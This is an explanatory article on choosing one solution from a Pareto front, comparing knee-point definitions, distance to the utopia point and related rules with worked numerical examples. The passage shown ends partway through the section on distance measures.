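# Choosing one solution from a Pareto front: knee point, distance to the utopia point and largest volume compared

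## Pareto fronts and the problem of picking one point

Multi-objective optimisation is the branch of mathematical optimisation that deals with problems whose objectives conflict, such as making a car both cheap and fast, or a list of recommendations both accurate and varied. Such a problem rarely has a single best answer. Instead it has a set of defensible answers, called the Pareto front, from which someone still has to choose one. The idea goes back to work that the economists Francis Ysidro Edgeworth and Vilfredo Pareto published in 1881 and 1906, but a dedicated research field formed only after 1970, as Zheng and Wang recount in *Multi-Objective Recommendations* (2021).

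### Dominance and the front

Emmerich and Deutz (2024), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, a set of lecture notes from Leiden University, start from a choice among four cars. The buyer wants a low price and a high top speed and cares about nothing else. (The last two columns of the table use a formula that follows below.)

| Car | Price (thousand euros) | Top speed (km/h) | Price loss, normalised | Speed loss, normalised |
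|---|---|---|---|---|
| VW Beetle | 3 | 120 | 0 | 1 |
| BMW | 50 | 210 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Lincoln | 60 | 130 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| Ferrari | 100 | 232 | 1 | 0 |

The BMW costs less than the Lincoln and goes faster, so a buyer who cares only about price and speed has no reason to take the Lincoln. One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one, so the BMW dominates the Lincoln. Neither the BMW nor the Beetle dominates the other, since the Beetle is cheaper and the BMW is faster. The Beetle, the BMW and the Ferrari are the only cars that no other car dominates, and their price and speed values make up the Pareto front.

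The front depends on the buyer's objectives and constraints. When Emmerich and Deutz add length as an objective to maximise, the eight-metre Lincoln joins the front. If the buyer instead refuses silver cars, the BMW drops out, and the Lincoln joins the front because only the BMW dominated it.

### Utopia point, nadir point and a common scale

Price should go down and speed should go up, which makes formulas awkward. The usual remedy is to multiply by −1 every objective that should go up. Each objective is then a loss, meaning that lower is better.

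The utopia point combines the best value of each objective. Here it is a car that costs 3,000 euros and reaches 232 km/h, which does not exist. The nadir point combines the worst value that each objective takes on the front, here 100,000 euros and 120 km/h. *A Survey of Decomposition-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) uses this definition, which is the usual one. Paparella, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Selection of Pareto-Optimal Solutions in Search and Recommendation*, instead take the worst value over all feasible solutions. The two definitions agree for the four cars. If we add a fifth car that costs 150,000 euros and reaches 100 km/h, the nadir moves to that car under the second definition but stays the same under the first.

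*Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (2026) proves that with two objectives, the nadir point follows directly from the two single-objective best points. For example, the cheapest car has the worst speed on the front, and the fastest has the worst price. The nadir point is harder to estimate with three or more objectives.

The two points together give a common scale. For an objective f with utopia value u and nadir value n, the normalised loss is

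(f − u) / (n − u)

which is 0 at the utopia value and 1 at the nadir value. The BMW's price loss is (50 − 3) / (100 − 3) = 0.48. Its speed loss, with the signs reversed, is (−210 + 232) / (−120 + 232) = 22/112, or 0.20. On this scale the utopia point sits at (0, 0) and the nadir point at (1, 1), and a front with two objectives runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

Distances and volumes mean little unless the objectives are normalised first, because a distance that adds euros to kilometres per hour depends on the units. Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2021), in *Single and Multi-objective Test Cases Prioritization for Self-driving Cars in Virtual Environments*, normalise their two objectives for this reason. The objectives are the diversity of a sequence of simulated driving tests and its running cost. The paper's printed formula for the utopia point takes the largest value of both objectives, although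 the method minimises cost. Converting all objectives to losses first prevents this kind of mistake.

### Convex, straight and concave fronts

Much of what follows depends on the shape of the front. The equal-loss point is where the two normalised losses are equal. On the straight front y = 1 − x it lies at (0.5, 0.5), so an even compromise gives up half the range on each objective. Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, uses two curved fronts with the same end points. The first bulges toward the utopia point, and its equal-loss point is about (0.373, 0.373). The second, y = 1 − 0.5x − 0.5x², bulges away from the utopia point. Its equal-loss point is about (0.562, 0.562), so an even compromise gives up more than half of each range.

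A front of the first kind is convex and one of the second kind is concave. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) defines convexity using the region made up of the front and everything worse than some point on it. The front is convex if a straight line between any two points in that region stays inside it. These names apply when both objectives are losses. If both are maximised, a front that bulges toward the top right corner looks concave, but it becomes convex when the objectives are negated to turn them into losses.

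The trade-off rate describes the same thing locally. It is the decrease in the second loss per unit increase in the first, or minus the slope of the front. In the car example, going from the Beetle to the BMW adds 90 km/h for 47,000 euros, about 1.9 km/h per thousand euros. Going from the BMW to the Ferrari adds 22 km/h for 50,000 euros, about 0.44 km/h per thousand. The rate falls like this along a convex front, stays constant along a straight one and rises along a concave one. On Frommann's concave curve, it rises from 0.5 at one end to 1.5 at the other.

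### The example front

The worked examples all use the curve y = 1 − √x, for x from 0 to 1, where x and y are two normalised losses. Its trade-off rate at any point is 1/(2√x).

| x | y | Trade-off rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | unbounded |
| 0.04 | 0.80 | 2.50 |
| 0.16 | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The front is convex and lopsided, with its equal-loss point at about (0.382, 0.382), close to that of Frommann's convex curve. At the left end, increasing x by 0.04 reduces y by 0.20, while at the right end the same reduction requires increasing x by 0.36. If the curve were symmetrical in the two losses, differences between selection rules would be much harder to see.

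### Weighted sums and the points they miss

The oldest way to get one answer from several objectives is to take their weighted sum. *ParetoChat* (2026) traces the method to a 1963 paper by Lotfi Zadeh. For two losses x and y, this means choosing a weight w between 0 and 1 and minimising wx + (1 − w)y. On a smooth convex front, the minimum lies where the trade-off rate equals w/(1 − w), because a small step along the front from there raises one weighted loss by as much as it lowers the other.

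On the example front this gives x = ((1 − w)/(2w))². Equal weights give (0.25, 0.50), a weight of 0.6 on x gives (0.11, 0.67), and a weight of 0.4 gives (0.56, 0.25). Any weight of one third or less gives the end point (1, 0), because the trade-off rate never falls below 0.5, so increasing x always lowers the weighted sum. Weights therefore give poor control over which point is selected, even where they work. Frommann tried 99 evenly spaced weights on the convex curve and found the selected points crowded at the ends. The formula of that curve implies that about half of the 99 land exactly on an end point.

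Minimizing a weighted sum of the losses never selects an interior point of a concave front. On Frommann's concave curve, for example, both losses are 0.562 at the equal-loss point, so the weighted sum there is 0.562 for any weights w and 1 − w. At the two end points the sums are w and 1 − w, and the smaller of these is at most 0.5, so one end always has a lower sum than the equal-loss point. The same holds for every other interior point of a concave front, because each lies on the worse side of the straight line between the ends, and no point on that line has a lower weighted sum than the better end. In Frommann's sweep, all 99 weights led to an end point.

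A weighted sum can also miss Pareto-optimal points in a finite list. A buyer who refuses silver cars is left with the Beetle, the Lincoln and the Ferrari. Neither of the others dominates the Lincoln, but no choice of weights selects it. Its normalised losses are 0.59 and 0.91, so its weighted sum is always at least 0.59, while the lower of the other two cars' weighted sums is never above 0.5. *ParetoChat* calls such a point unsupported, which is the standard term.

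*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) gives two theorems in favour of the weighted-sum method. If all weights are positive, the minimiser is always Pareto-optimal. If the front is also convex, every point on it minimises the weighted sum for some set of weights. In a practical problem, the shape of the front may be unknown beforehand, so it may be unclear whether the second theorem applies.

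### Choosing before, during or after

A Pareto front narrows a decision by showing which compromises are possible, but choosing one is a further step. Emmerich and Deutz make this point about the car example, and Frommann makes it about engineering design. The choice requires preferences, and Emmerich and Deutz's tutorial classifies methods by when a decision maker supplies them.

The decision maker can state preferences before the optimisation, by fixing weights, capping one objective or setting a target for each, and get a single solution. A car buyer who asks for "the fastest car under 60,000 euros" gets the BMW, but commits without knowing how the choice would change if the budget were a few thousand euros higher or lower. Choosing after the optimisation lets the decision maker see the whole front, which makes the choice better informed but takes more work, especially with many objectives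 or solutions. In interactive methods, the algorithm produces a few candidates, the decision maker reacts to them, and the search continues.

Zheng and Wang add a fourth case, in which no decision maker is available or the one available cannot choose. They consider this the normal situation in recommender systems, where a company must deploy one model. It also arises in laboratory work. The method in *CrystalMO-TuRBO* (2026) fits a crystal structure to two kinds of diffraction data at once and produces a front of possible fits, but researchers need a single set of structural parameters to report in a paper and to compare with the results of older methods.

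Three rules for this fourth case have become common, and none of them asks anyone for weights:

- The knee rule is to take the point where the front bends most sharply, so that a small gain on one objective would cost a large loss on another.
- The distance rule is to take the point closest to the utopia point.
- The volume rule is to take the point that spans the largest box when measured from a bad reference point.

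Paparella and colleagues recommend mathematical selection as "consistent, objective, and impartial", but Zheng and Wang call it guessing on behalf of the absent decision maker, and Frommann warns against treating any formula that ranks the points of a front as a neutral last step. Each rule is consistent, since anyone who applies it to the same front with the same settings gets the same point. It is harder to call the rules impartial, because each has preferences built into its formula.

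### A confusion of names

The literature does not agree on its vocabulary, and some of the disagreements change which point comes out.

Many papers, including *CrystalMO-TuRBO*, use "utopia" and "ideal" as synonyms. Others distinguish them. *Algorithms for Generating Pareto Fronts of Multi-objective Integer and Mixed-Integer Programming Problems* (2019) defines the utopia vector as the ideal vector minus a small positive amount on each objective, so each of its values is slightly better than the best achievable on that objective alone. If the amount is tiny, it hardly affects the distance to the point. The "utopia line" in Zheng and Wang's tutorial joins the points that are best on each single objective. For the cars, it would run from the Beetle to the Ferrari, well away from the utopia point.

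"Knee" is the most misleading term. In *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions*, Giovannelli, Raimundo and Vicente (2026) observe that the verbal definition is widely shared but no quantitative definition is widely accepted. Birchler and colleagues use the word for the solutions closest to the utopia point, which is the distance rule. When a paper says "we selected the knee", readers therefore have to check the formula to know what was selected.

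Hypervolume was first used to score an entire front by the volume that all its points cover together. Paparella and colleagues apply it to one solution at a time. They call the resulting shape a hypercube, although its sides are usually unequal, because each side is the solution's gain over the reference point on one objective. With two objectives the shape is a rectangle, and with three it is a box. For the BMW, the gains measured from the nadir point are 0.52 on price and 0.80 on speed, which gives a volume of 0.41.

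## Knee points: the competing definitions and what each one finds

Branke, Deb and colleagues (2004) argued in *Finding knees in multi-objective optimization* that the most interesting solutions on a front are its knees, which they defined as solutions from which a slight gain on one objective requires a large loss on another. Giovannelli and colleagues use almost the same definition, but they require a large loss whichever objective improves slightly.

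The change from "one" to "any" matters because only the "any objective" wording describes a place to stop. At the point (0.04, 0.80) on the example front, reducing x slightly raises y by 2.5 times as much, so the point meets the "one objective" wording. But reducing y slightly raises x by only 0.4 times as much, so a decision maker has good reason to move further along the front.

The BMW from the car example meets the stronger wording, because switching to the Beetle or the Ferrari loses more than it gains. Switching to the Beetle reduces normalised price loss by 0.48 but increases speed loss by 0.80, about 1.7 units lost per unit gained. Switching to the Ferrari reduces speed loss by 0.20 but increases price loss by 0.52, about 2.6 units lost per unit gained.

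On a smooth curve, no point can meet the stronger wording for very small steps. If the trade-off rate at a point is t, a tiny decrease in x increases y by t times as much, and a tiny decrease in y increases x by 1/t times as much. The factors t and 1/t cannot both exceed 1. The loss can exceed the gain in both directions only at a corner, where the rate jumps, or over larger steps along a stretch that bends quickly.

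Formal definitions avoid this difficulty in different ways, and they find different points. Heidari, Qing and colleagues (2022) write in *Finding Knees in Bayesian Multi-Objective Optimization* that knee-seeking algorithms are hard to compare because each uses its own definition.

### Distance from the line between the ends

Gupta, Pratihar and Deb (2025) credit Das with first identifying the knee as the desirable region of a front. The definition that goes back to that work uses the straight line between the two single-objective best points. The knee is the front point farthest from this line on the utopia side. This is the boundary-distance knee, which some authors call the bulge knee because the front bulges most there.

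In normalised losses the line runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0), so its equation is x + y = 1. A point below the line lies at a distance of

(1 − x − y) / √2

from it. The factor √2 is the same for all points, so the ranking depends only on the gap 1 − x − y. On the example front, where y = 1 − √x, the gap is √x − x. It is zero at both ends and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at x = 0.25. The boundary-distance knee of the example front is therefore (0.25, 0.50). Among the cars, the BMW has a gap of 0.32, the Beetle and the Ferrari have gaps of zero, and the dominated Lincoln lies on the wrong side of the line.

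At the farthest point of a smooth front, the front runs parallel to the line, because otherwise a small step along the front in one direction would increase the distance. After normalisation, the line falls by one unit of y for each unit of x, so the trade-off rate at the knee is 1. Changing the units of the objectives does not change which point is farthest, because stretching an axis multiplies every point's distance from the line by the same factor.

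The Kneedle algorithm applies this idea to any list of points that traces a curve. It smooths the curve, rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1, subtracts the diagonal and looks for peaks in the difference. A sensitivity setting controls how far the difference must drop after a peak before the algorithm reports a knee. *HMAMP* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used Kneedle to design antimicrobial peptides, short chains of amino acids that attack bacteria. A peptide should work at a low concentration but leave red blood cells intact, and these aims conflict. A generative model proposed candidates, trained predictors estimated their properties, and Kneedle picked from the resulting front. The paper presents this as a way to avoid laborious manual screening.

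Heidari and colleagues search for the same point without first computing the whole front, for problems where one evaluation can take hours or days. They use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the evaluations made so far and uses it to choose the next one. Their method alternates between searching for the two ends of the front and searching for the point farthest from the line between them. It rotates the axes to make this line horizontal, so that the distance from it is a single coordinate. On the benchmark problems, the method found a satisfactory knee in about 200 evaluations or fewer. For the two-objective benchmarks, the reference answer came from an evolutionary algorithm with 200 candidates over 200 generations, or about 40,000 evaluations. The paper also uses "knee" for the point with the largest box volume, which is the point the volume rule selects.

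The line depends entirely on its two end points, which can be a weakness because solutions of little interest then affect which one the rule selects. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp, in *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making*, point out that trade-offs are often extreme near the single-objective best points, and that decision makers have little interest in solutions there. The left end of the example front has such extreme trade-offs. If the front began at (0.04, 0.80) instead of (0, 1), the line to (1, 0) would fall by 0.83 units of y per unit of x, and the point farthest from it would be (0.36, 0.40) instead of (0.25, 0.50).

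### The proof that the knee has the smallest Manhattan distance

Chiu, Yen and Juan (2016), in *Minimum Manhattan Distance Approach to Multiple Criteria Decision Making in Multiobjective Optimization*, find a knee by comparing solutions two at a time. For a move from solution A to solution B, they express the change in each objective as a percentage of that objective's range over the available solutions and add up the percentages. They call the total the net improvement and prefer B if it is positive. For example, if the move worsens one objective by 20% and improves two others by 15% each, the net improvement is 10%, so they prefer B.

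In the car example, moving from the Beetle to the BMW worsens price by 48% of its range and improves speed by 80% of its range, a net improvement of 32%. Moving from the BMW to the Ferrari worsens price by 52% and improves speed by 20%, a net loss of 32%, so the BMW is better in both comparisons.

The outcome of a knockout tournament of this kind does not depend on the order of the matches. The proof takes three short steps.

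1. Let f₁, f₂ and so on be the objectives, all of them losses, and let L₁, L₂ and so on be their ranges. The net improvement from A to B is the sum over all objectives of (fₙ(A) − fₙ(B)) / Lₙ. Write S(A) for the sum of fₙ(A) / Lₙ over all objectives. The net improvement is then S(A) − S(B), so B beats A exactly when S(B) is smaller than S(A).
2. The tournament therefore always ends with the solution that has the smallest S, whatever the order of the matches. S is a weighted sum in which each objective has the weight 1/Lₙ. Solutions with equal S tie, and the proof groups them together as one joint winner.
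3. Let uₙ be the best value of objective n. Subtracting uₙ / Lₙ from each term turns it into (fₙ − uₙ) / Lₙ, the normalised loss. The subtraction lowers every solution's total by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Normalised losses are never negative, so their sum is the Manhattan distance from the utopia point: the length of the route to that point for someone who can only walk parallel to the axes.

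The solution that wins the pairwise comparisons is therefore the one with the smallest Manhattan distance. The argument doesn't require a smooth front or derivatives, so it applies to a list of four cars as well as to a continuous curve. Chiu and colleagues also ran all three procedures on test problems with two, three and five objectives, and on each problem the procedures gave the same solution. On the two-objective problem, which had 16 solutions, the winner had a Manhattan distance of 0.669.

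Steps 2 and 3 always give the same ranking in exact arithmetic, but Chiu and colleagues prefer step 3. If an objective takes values such as 10,001 and 10,002, the terms fₙ / Lₙ are very large and nearly equal, and rounding can hide the differences between solutions. Step 3 avoids this by subtracting the best value first.

With two objectives, the boundary-distance knee is always the solution with the smallest Manhattan distance to the utopia point. The gap between a solution and the boundary line is 1 − x − y, and its Manhattan distance is x + y. The gap equals 1 minus the distance, so it is largest where the distance is smallest.

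### Three objectives or more

With three objectives, the line through the single-objective best points becomes a plane. The distance below this plane is a constant minus a weighted sum of the losses, so the boundary-distance knee still minimises some weighted sum. The weights depend on the tilt of the plane and need not be equal, even after normalisation. *A Theoretical and Algorithmic Characterization of Bulge Knees* studies the relation between bulge knees and the weighted-sum method.

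With two objectives, the best solution on one loss is also the worst on the other, so the normalised losses add up to 1 at both ends of the front. With three objectives, the best solution on one loss may be only moderately bad on the others. In the front of five designs below, the first three are each best on one loss, and the plane through them is 4a + 3b + 2c = 5, where a, b and c are the three normalised losses.

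| Design | a | b | c | Manhattan distance | 4a + 3b + 2c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Best on b | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Best on c | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| P | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.3 |

Design P lies farthest below the plane, so it is the boundary-distance knee. Design Q has the smallest Manhattan distance, so it wins the pairwise comparisons. The plane gives the first loss twice the weight of the third, although no one has said the first loss matters more. Such a plane can even give a loss a negative weight. A paper that reports a knee for three or more objectives should therefore state which of the two formulas it used.

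### Equal trade-off rates and the least worst trade-off

A knee can also be defined as the point where the trade-off rate is 1, meaning that a small increase in either loss brings an equal decrease in the other. The boundary-distance knee has this rate, and on the example front both definitions give (0.25, 0.50).

Giovannelli and colleagues arrive at such a point by formalising the verbal definition directly. They look for the solution with the least maximal change, or the least bad worst-case trade-off. With two objectives, moving away from a smooth point with trade-off rate t loses t units of one objective per unit gained in the other, and moving the opposite way loses 1/t. The worst-case trade-off is therefore the larger of t and 1/t. The table shows how it varies along the example front.

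| Point | Cost per unit saved on x | Cost per unit saved on y | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.04, 0.80) | 2.50 | 0.40 | 2.50 |
| (0.16, 0.60) | 1.25 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| (0.25, 0.50) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0.36, 0.40) | 0.83 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| (0.64, 0.20) | 0.63 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

The last column is smallest at (0.25, 0.50), where the tangent corresponds to equal weights on the two losses. On a smooth front, the rates of deterioration in the two directions multiply to 1, so the point where the larger rate is smallest is also the point where the smaller rate is largest. This is as close as a smooth front comes to the verbal definition, which asks for a large deterioration.

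The method computes this point from derivatives, which saves mapping the whole front first. Consider a weighted sum wf + (1 − w)g of two losses that both depend on some design variables z. At the minimum, the gradient of the sum is zero. If w changes slightly, the minimum moves, and differentiating the zero-gradient condition shows how far:

(wF + (1 − w)G) · dz/dw = −(∇f − ∇g)

Here ∇f and ∇g are the gradients of the two losses, and F and G are their matrices of second derivatives. Multiplying dz/dw by each gradient gives the rate at which that loss changes with w. Giovannelli and colleagues call this information Pareto sensitivity and the solution it leads to the sensitivity knee, or "snee".

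For example, a problem with one design variable z between 0 and 1 has the losses f = z² and g = 1 − z. Eliminating z gives g = 1 − √f, which is the example front. For w = 0.6, the minimum is at z = 1/3, and the equation gives dz/dw = −1.39. As w rises, f falls at a rate of 0.93 and g rises at a rate of 1.39, so g rises by 1.5 units for each unit that f falls. For w = 0.5, the minimum is at z = 0.5 and both rates equal 2, so one loss rises as much as the other falls. A search over w can use these rates to reach 0.5.

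Someone who already has a solution can also use the same information to explore nearby alternatives, by following the directions in which the objectives change fastest. The approach covers problems with and without constraints, but it requires first and second derivatives of the objectives, or approximations of them, which a list of cars doesn't have.

### Angles and curvature

Another family of definitions looks for the sharpest bend in the front. The angle-based method of Branke and colleagues connects each solution to its left and right neighbours and measures the angle between the two lines. The angle is 180° where the front is straight and, in the convention Gupta and colleagues use, larger where the front bulges toward the utopia point.

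On seven points of the example front, at x = 0, 0.04, 0.16, 0.25, 0.36, 0.64 and 1, the largest angle is at (0.04, 0.80). The line to its left neighbour descends at 78.7° and the line to its right neighbour at 59.0°, so the front turns by 19.7°. At (0.25, 0.50), it turns by 5.7°. The two end points have only one neighbour each, so this angle can't be calculated for them.

The angle at a solution depends heavily on how closely the solutions are spaced. Along a smooth curve, the turn between neighbours is roughly the curvature multiplied by the distance between them, so doubling the number of solutions roughly halves the turn at each one. Gupta and colleagues had this problem on a benchmark with 1,000 solutions and four knees. They measured the angle at each solution using its first, second, third and fourth neighbours on each side, and took the largest. They accepted solutions above 180.1°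 when using only the nearest neighbours, and above 180.3° when using the largest of the four angles. The four-neighbour version identified the knees more effectively.

These thresholds do not transfer to other problems. If 1,000 evenly spaced solutions covered the example front, the nearest-neighbour angle at (0.25, 0.50) would be about 180.06°, below the first threshold, and only solutions with x below about 0.11 would pass. With 100 solutions, the entire front would pass.

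Curvature removes the dependence on spacing. For a curve y(x) it equals

|y″| / (1 + y′²)^(3/2)

where y′ and y″ are the first and second derivatives. On the example front this simplifies to 2 / (1 + 4x)^(3/2). The curvature is 2 at x = 0, 0.71 at x = 0.25 and 0.18 at x = 1. The front is part of a parabola lying on its side, and a parabola bends most at its tip, which here is the end point (0, 1).

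The end point (0, 1) is a poor choice by the verbal definition, because increasing x by 0.04 from there reduces y by 0.20, five times as much. Curvature measures how quickly the trade-off rate changes, not how large it is. The bend is sharp near (0, 1) because the rate drops from an unlimited value to 2.5 within the first 0.04 units of x, but a decision maker would still want to keep moving right. Curvature works as intended when the sharp bend falls where the rate crosses 1, as on a symmetrical front that bends only in the middle.

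In *Stochastic set-valued optimization and its application to robust learning*, Giovannelli, Tan and Vicente (2026) use a curvature-based knee to pick one trained machine-learning model from a Pareto front. They train on two or four objectives that describe both the low and the high end of the distribution of losses, instead of the average alone. In their tests, the selected models were more robust than models trained on the average loss when the test data differed from the training data, and they stayed competitive in accuracy. The tests compare the whole procedure with ordinary training, so they do not show whether another point on the same front would have done better.

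### Counting weights

The last family of definitions considers many possible decision makers, each with different weights. Branke and colleagues proposed one such definition along with their angle method. Suppose that a decision maker wants to minimise wx + (1 − w)y, where w is unknown and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. A solution's expected marginal utility is the average, over all w, of how much worse the decision maker would do without that solution. For each w, this loss is the difference between the best and second-best values of wx + (1 − w)y if the solution is the best, and zero otherwise.

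Gupta and colleagues give the formula for the weight at which two neighbouring solutions tie. If going from one to the other lowers y by Δy and raises x by Δx, they tie at

w = Δy / (Δx + Δy)

Each solution on a convex front is best for the weights between the one where it ties with its left neighbour and the one where it ties with its right neighbour. A simpler measure ignores the charges and uses only the width of this interval, which is the share of all weights for which the solution is best.

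For the cars, the Beetle and the BMW tie at w = 0.62, and the BMW and the Ferrari tie at w = 0.28. The Beetle wins 38% of the weights, the BMW 35% and the Ferrari 28%. Counting weights therefore picks the Beetle, although the BMW is the knee by every distance-based definition. The difference is larger in the average charge, which is 0.09 for the Beetle and 0.03 for the BMW, because people who care almost only about price would lose a lot without the Beetle, while people with balanced weights could switch from the BMW to one of the other two cars.

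On the continuous example front, every weight of one third or less selects (1, 0), as the weighted-sum formula showed. At most one weight selects each of the other points, so counting weights selects (1, 0) by a wide margin. The table compares the measures on the seven listed points.

| Point | Gap 1 − x − y | Turn between neighbours | Share of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | none | 17% |
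| (0.04, 0.80) | 0.16 | 19.7° | 21% |
| (0.16, 0.60) | 0.24 | 11.0° | 10% |
| (0.25, 0.50) | 0.25 | 5.7° | 5% |
| (0.36, 0.40) | 0.24 | 6.7° | 6% |
| (0.64, 0.20) | 0.16 | 6.5° | 6% |
| (1, 0) | 0 | none | 36% |

The boundary-distance knee has the largest gap but the smallest turn and the smallest share of weights. Its turn and share are small partly because its neighbours are closer than those of the other points. The turns and shares move together because both depend on how the trade-off rate t changes from one side of a point to the other. The turn is the change in arctan(t), and the share is the change in t/(1 + t). Away from the ends, counting weights is therefore another way to measure how much the front bends.

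The angle is undefined at the ends of the front because an end point has only one neighbour. Counting weights still works there, but it gives an end point every weight beyond the one at which it ties with that neighbour. An algorithm that counts weights must therefore either accept that end points often win or exclude them. If we exclude the end points in the table, (0.04, 0.80) comes first with 21% of the weights.

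Branke and colleagues designed the measure to guide an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of solutions over many generations, rather than to make a single final choice. Such algorithms usually favour solutions in sparsely populated parts of the front, to cover all of it. Replacing that criterion with the angle or the expected marginal utility makes the population gather around bends, which gives the decision maker a short list. Gupta and colleagues found that the utility version spread its solutions more evenly over the knee regions, while the angle version concentrated on the sharpest points.

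Chiu and colleagues object that angles suit only two objectives. Expected utility extends to any number of objectives, but it needs a set of weights, and they find it unclear how sampled weights could define a unique knee. The choice of a uniform distribution can also affect the result. If the weights for the cars came only from the range 0.3 to 0.6, the BMW would be the best car for every weight.

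### When a front has a knee

A straight front has no knee in any useful sense. All of its points have the same trade-off rate and the same Manhattan distance, and the turn is zero everywhere. Chiu and colleagues note that their method then selects every point. The method that counts weights gives half of them to each end, because the points in between match the ends only at w = 0.5. On a concave front, the Manhattan rule selects the ends.

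A smooth convex front with two normalised losses always has a point where the trade-off rate is 1, because the rate averages 1 between (0, 1) and (1, 0). The boundary-distance rule and the least worst trade-off therefore always return a point, even if the front is almost straight. On y = 1 − 1.01x + 0.01x², which looks straight when plotted, both rules return the point at x = 0.5, although it lies only 0.0025 below the line joining the endpoints.

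Giovannelli and colleagues complain that most existing detectors return intermediate points of the front, where the trade-off need not be marked. The example front supports this. At the boundary-distance knee (0.25, 0.50), reducing x by 0.10 raises y by 0.113, and reducing y by 0.10 raises x by 0.11. These exchanges are close to one for one, whereas at a knee a small improvement in one objective should cause a large deterioration in the other. The boundary distance is also nearly flat around its peak, with all points with x between 0.16 and 0.36 reaching at least 96% of the maximum, so a little noise in the objective values could move the selected point anywhere in that range.

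The smallest Manhattan distance from the front to the utopia point can help separate a pronounced knee from a point that only meets the definition, since Chiu and colleagues observe that this distance shrinks as the front bends more sharply. It is 1 for a straight front with two objectives and approaches 0 as the front nears the utopia point. The example front scores 0.75, the cars 0.68 and the test problem with 16 solutions 0.67. For comparison, a front of two straight segments that meet at (0.1, 0.1) scores 0.2, and moving away from that corner in either direction worsens one objective by nine units for each unit gained in the other.

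A threshold on the trade-off itself is closer to the verbal definition. One could call a solution a knee only if every move away from it that improves one objective by at least, say, 0.1 worsens the other by at least 1.5 times as much. The BMW passes this test among the cars. On the example front, (0.25, 0.50) fails because the ratio is only about 1.1 in both directions, and the other points fail by more in one direction. But someone has to choose 1.5 and 0.1, just as someone has to choose the angle thresholds of Gupta and colleagues and the sensitivity setting in Kneedle. Without such a setting, a detector cannot report that the front has no knee, but choosing the setting means judging how strong a trade-off must be, which is a preference.

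Solutions near the ends of a front can also behave like knees, and Deb and Gupta (2011) introduced the name edge-knee for them in *Understanding knee points in bicriteria problems and their implications as preferred solution*. For example, if two straight segments meet at (0.02, 0.10), the corner is almost at the left end, yet moving away from it adds 45 units of y per unit saved on x, or about 10 units of x per unit saved on y. The boundary-distance rule finds this corner. Giovannelli and colleagues give cases in which the knee falls on the edge itself. This can happen when the objectives are not normalised. If y on the example front were in units ten times smaller, the trade-off rate would never drop below 5, and the least worst trade-off would be at the end (1, 0).

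Deb and Gupta claim that a knee, if one exists, is almost always the preferred solution. They support this by arguing that established solutions to many familiar tasks, including regression, sorting, clustering and several engineering designs, are knees when the task is written as a conflict between two goals. This is evidence that people often choose knees without calling them that. It is weaker evidence for any single formula, because the article reviews several definitions, and it is also weak evidence about fronts with only a slight bend. They also define a knee region for problems where a whole set of solutions behaves like a knee.

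Some fronts have more than one knee region. Gupta and colleagues optimised the walk of a small humanoid robot for low power consumption and a large margin of balance. The front had one knee region for the part of the step in which the robot stands on one leg, and two for the part in which both feet touch the ground. A boundary-distance rule would select only the region with the larger gap. The angle and utility methods find both, and the designer still has to decide how much balance the robot should give up to save power.

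## Distance to the utopia point

Every front has a point closest to the utopia point, even a front with no clear bend, so the distance rule selects a solution where a knee detector may find none. The solution it selects depends on how one measures distance.

The management scientist P. L. Yu introduced a class of such measures in *A Class of Solutions for Group Decision Problems* (1973). Yu was studying group choice, where the utopia point gives each member of the group the best outcome that member could get, and a decision's distance from that point is the group's regret. In *Compromise Solutions, Domination Structures, and Salukvadze's Solution* (1974), Yu and Leitmann point out that the same mathematics applies to one person with several objectives. They also show that Salukvadze's rule for control problems, which minimises the straight-line distance, belongs to Yu's class. Milan Zeleny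 used the now usual name, compromise programming, as a chapter title in 1973. Emmerich and Deutz use the same name for a different method, which caps every objective except one.

### The family of distances

For two normalised losses x and y with weights w₁ and w₂, the distance with exponent p is

(w₁xᵖ + w₂yᵖ)^(1/p)

where p is at least 1. The root does not affect the ranking, so it can be left out. For p = ∞ the distance is the larger of w₁x and w₂y. Further objectives add further terms. The weights below are all 1 unless the text gives others.

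With p = 1, the distance is the sum of the losses, known as the Manhattan distance, and with two objectives the closest point is the boundary-distance knee. Raising a loss by 0.1 adds the same amount to the distance wherever the loss starts. With p = 2, the Euclidean distance, an increase matters more when the loss is already large. For example, going from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to the sum of squares, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. With p = ∞, only the largest loss counts, so the other can rise without changing the distance until the two are equal.

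The table shows the closest point on the example front for five values of p.

| p | Closest point | Sum of losses | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.250, 0.500) | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 2 | (0.348, 0.410) | 0.758 | 0.410 |
| 3 | (0.363, 0.398) | 0.760 | 0.398 |
| 10 | (0.377, 0.386) | 0.763 | 0.386 |
| ∞ | (0.382, 0.382) | 0.764 | 0.382 |

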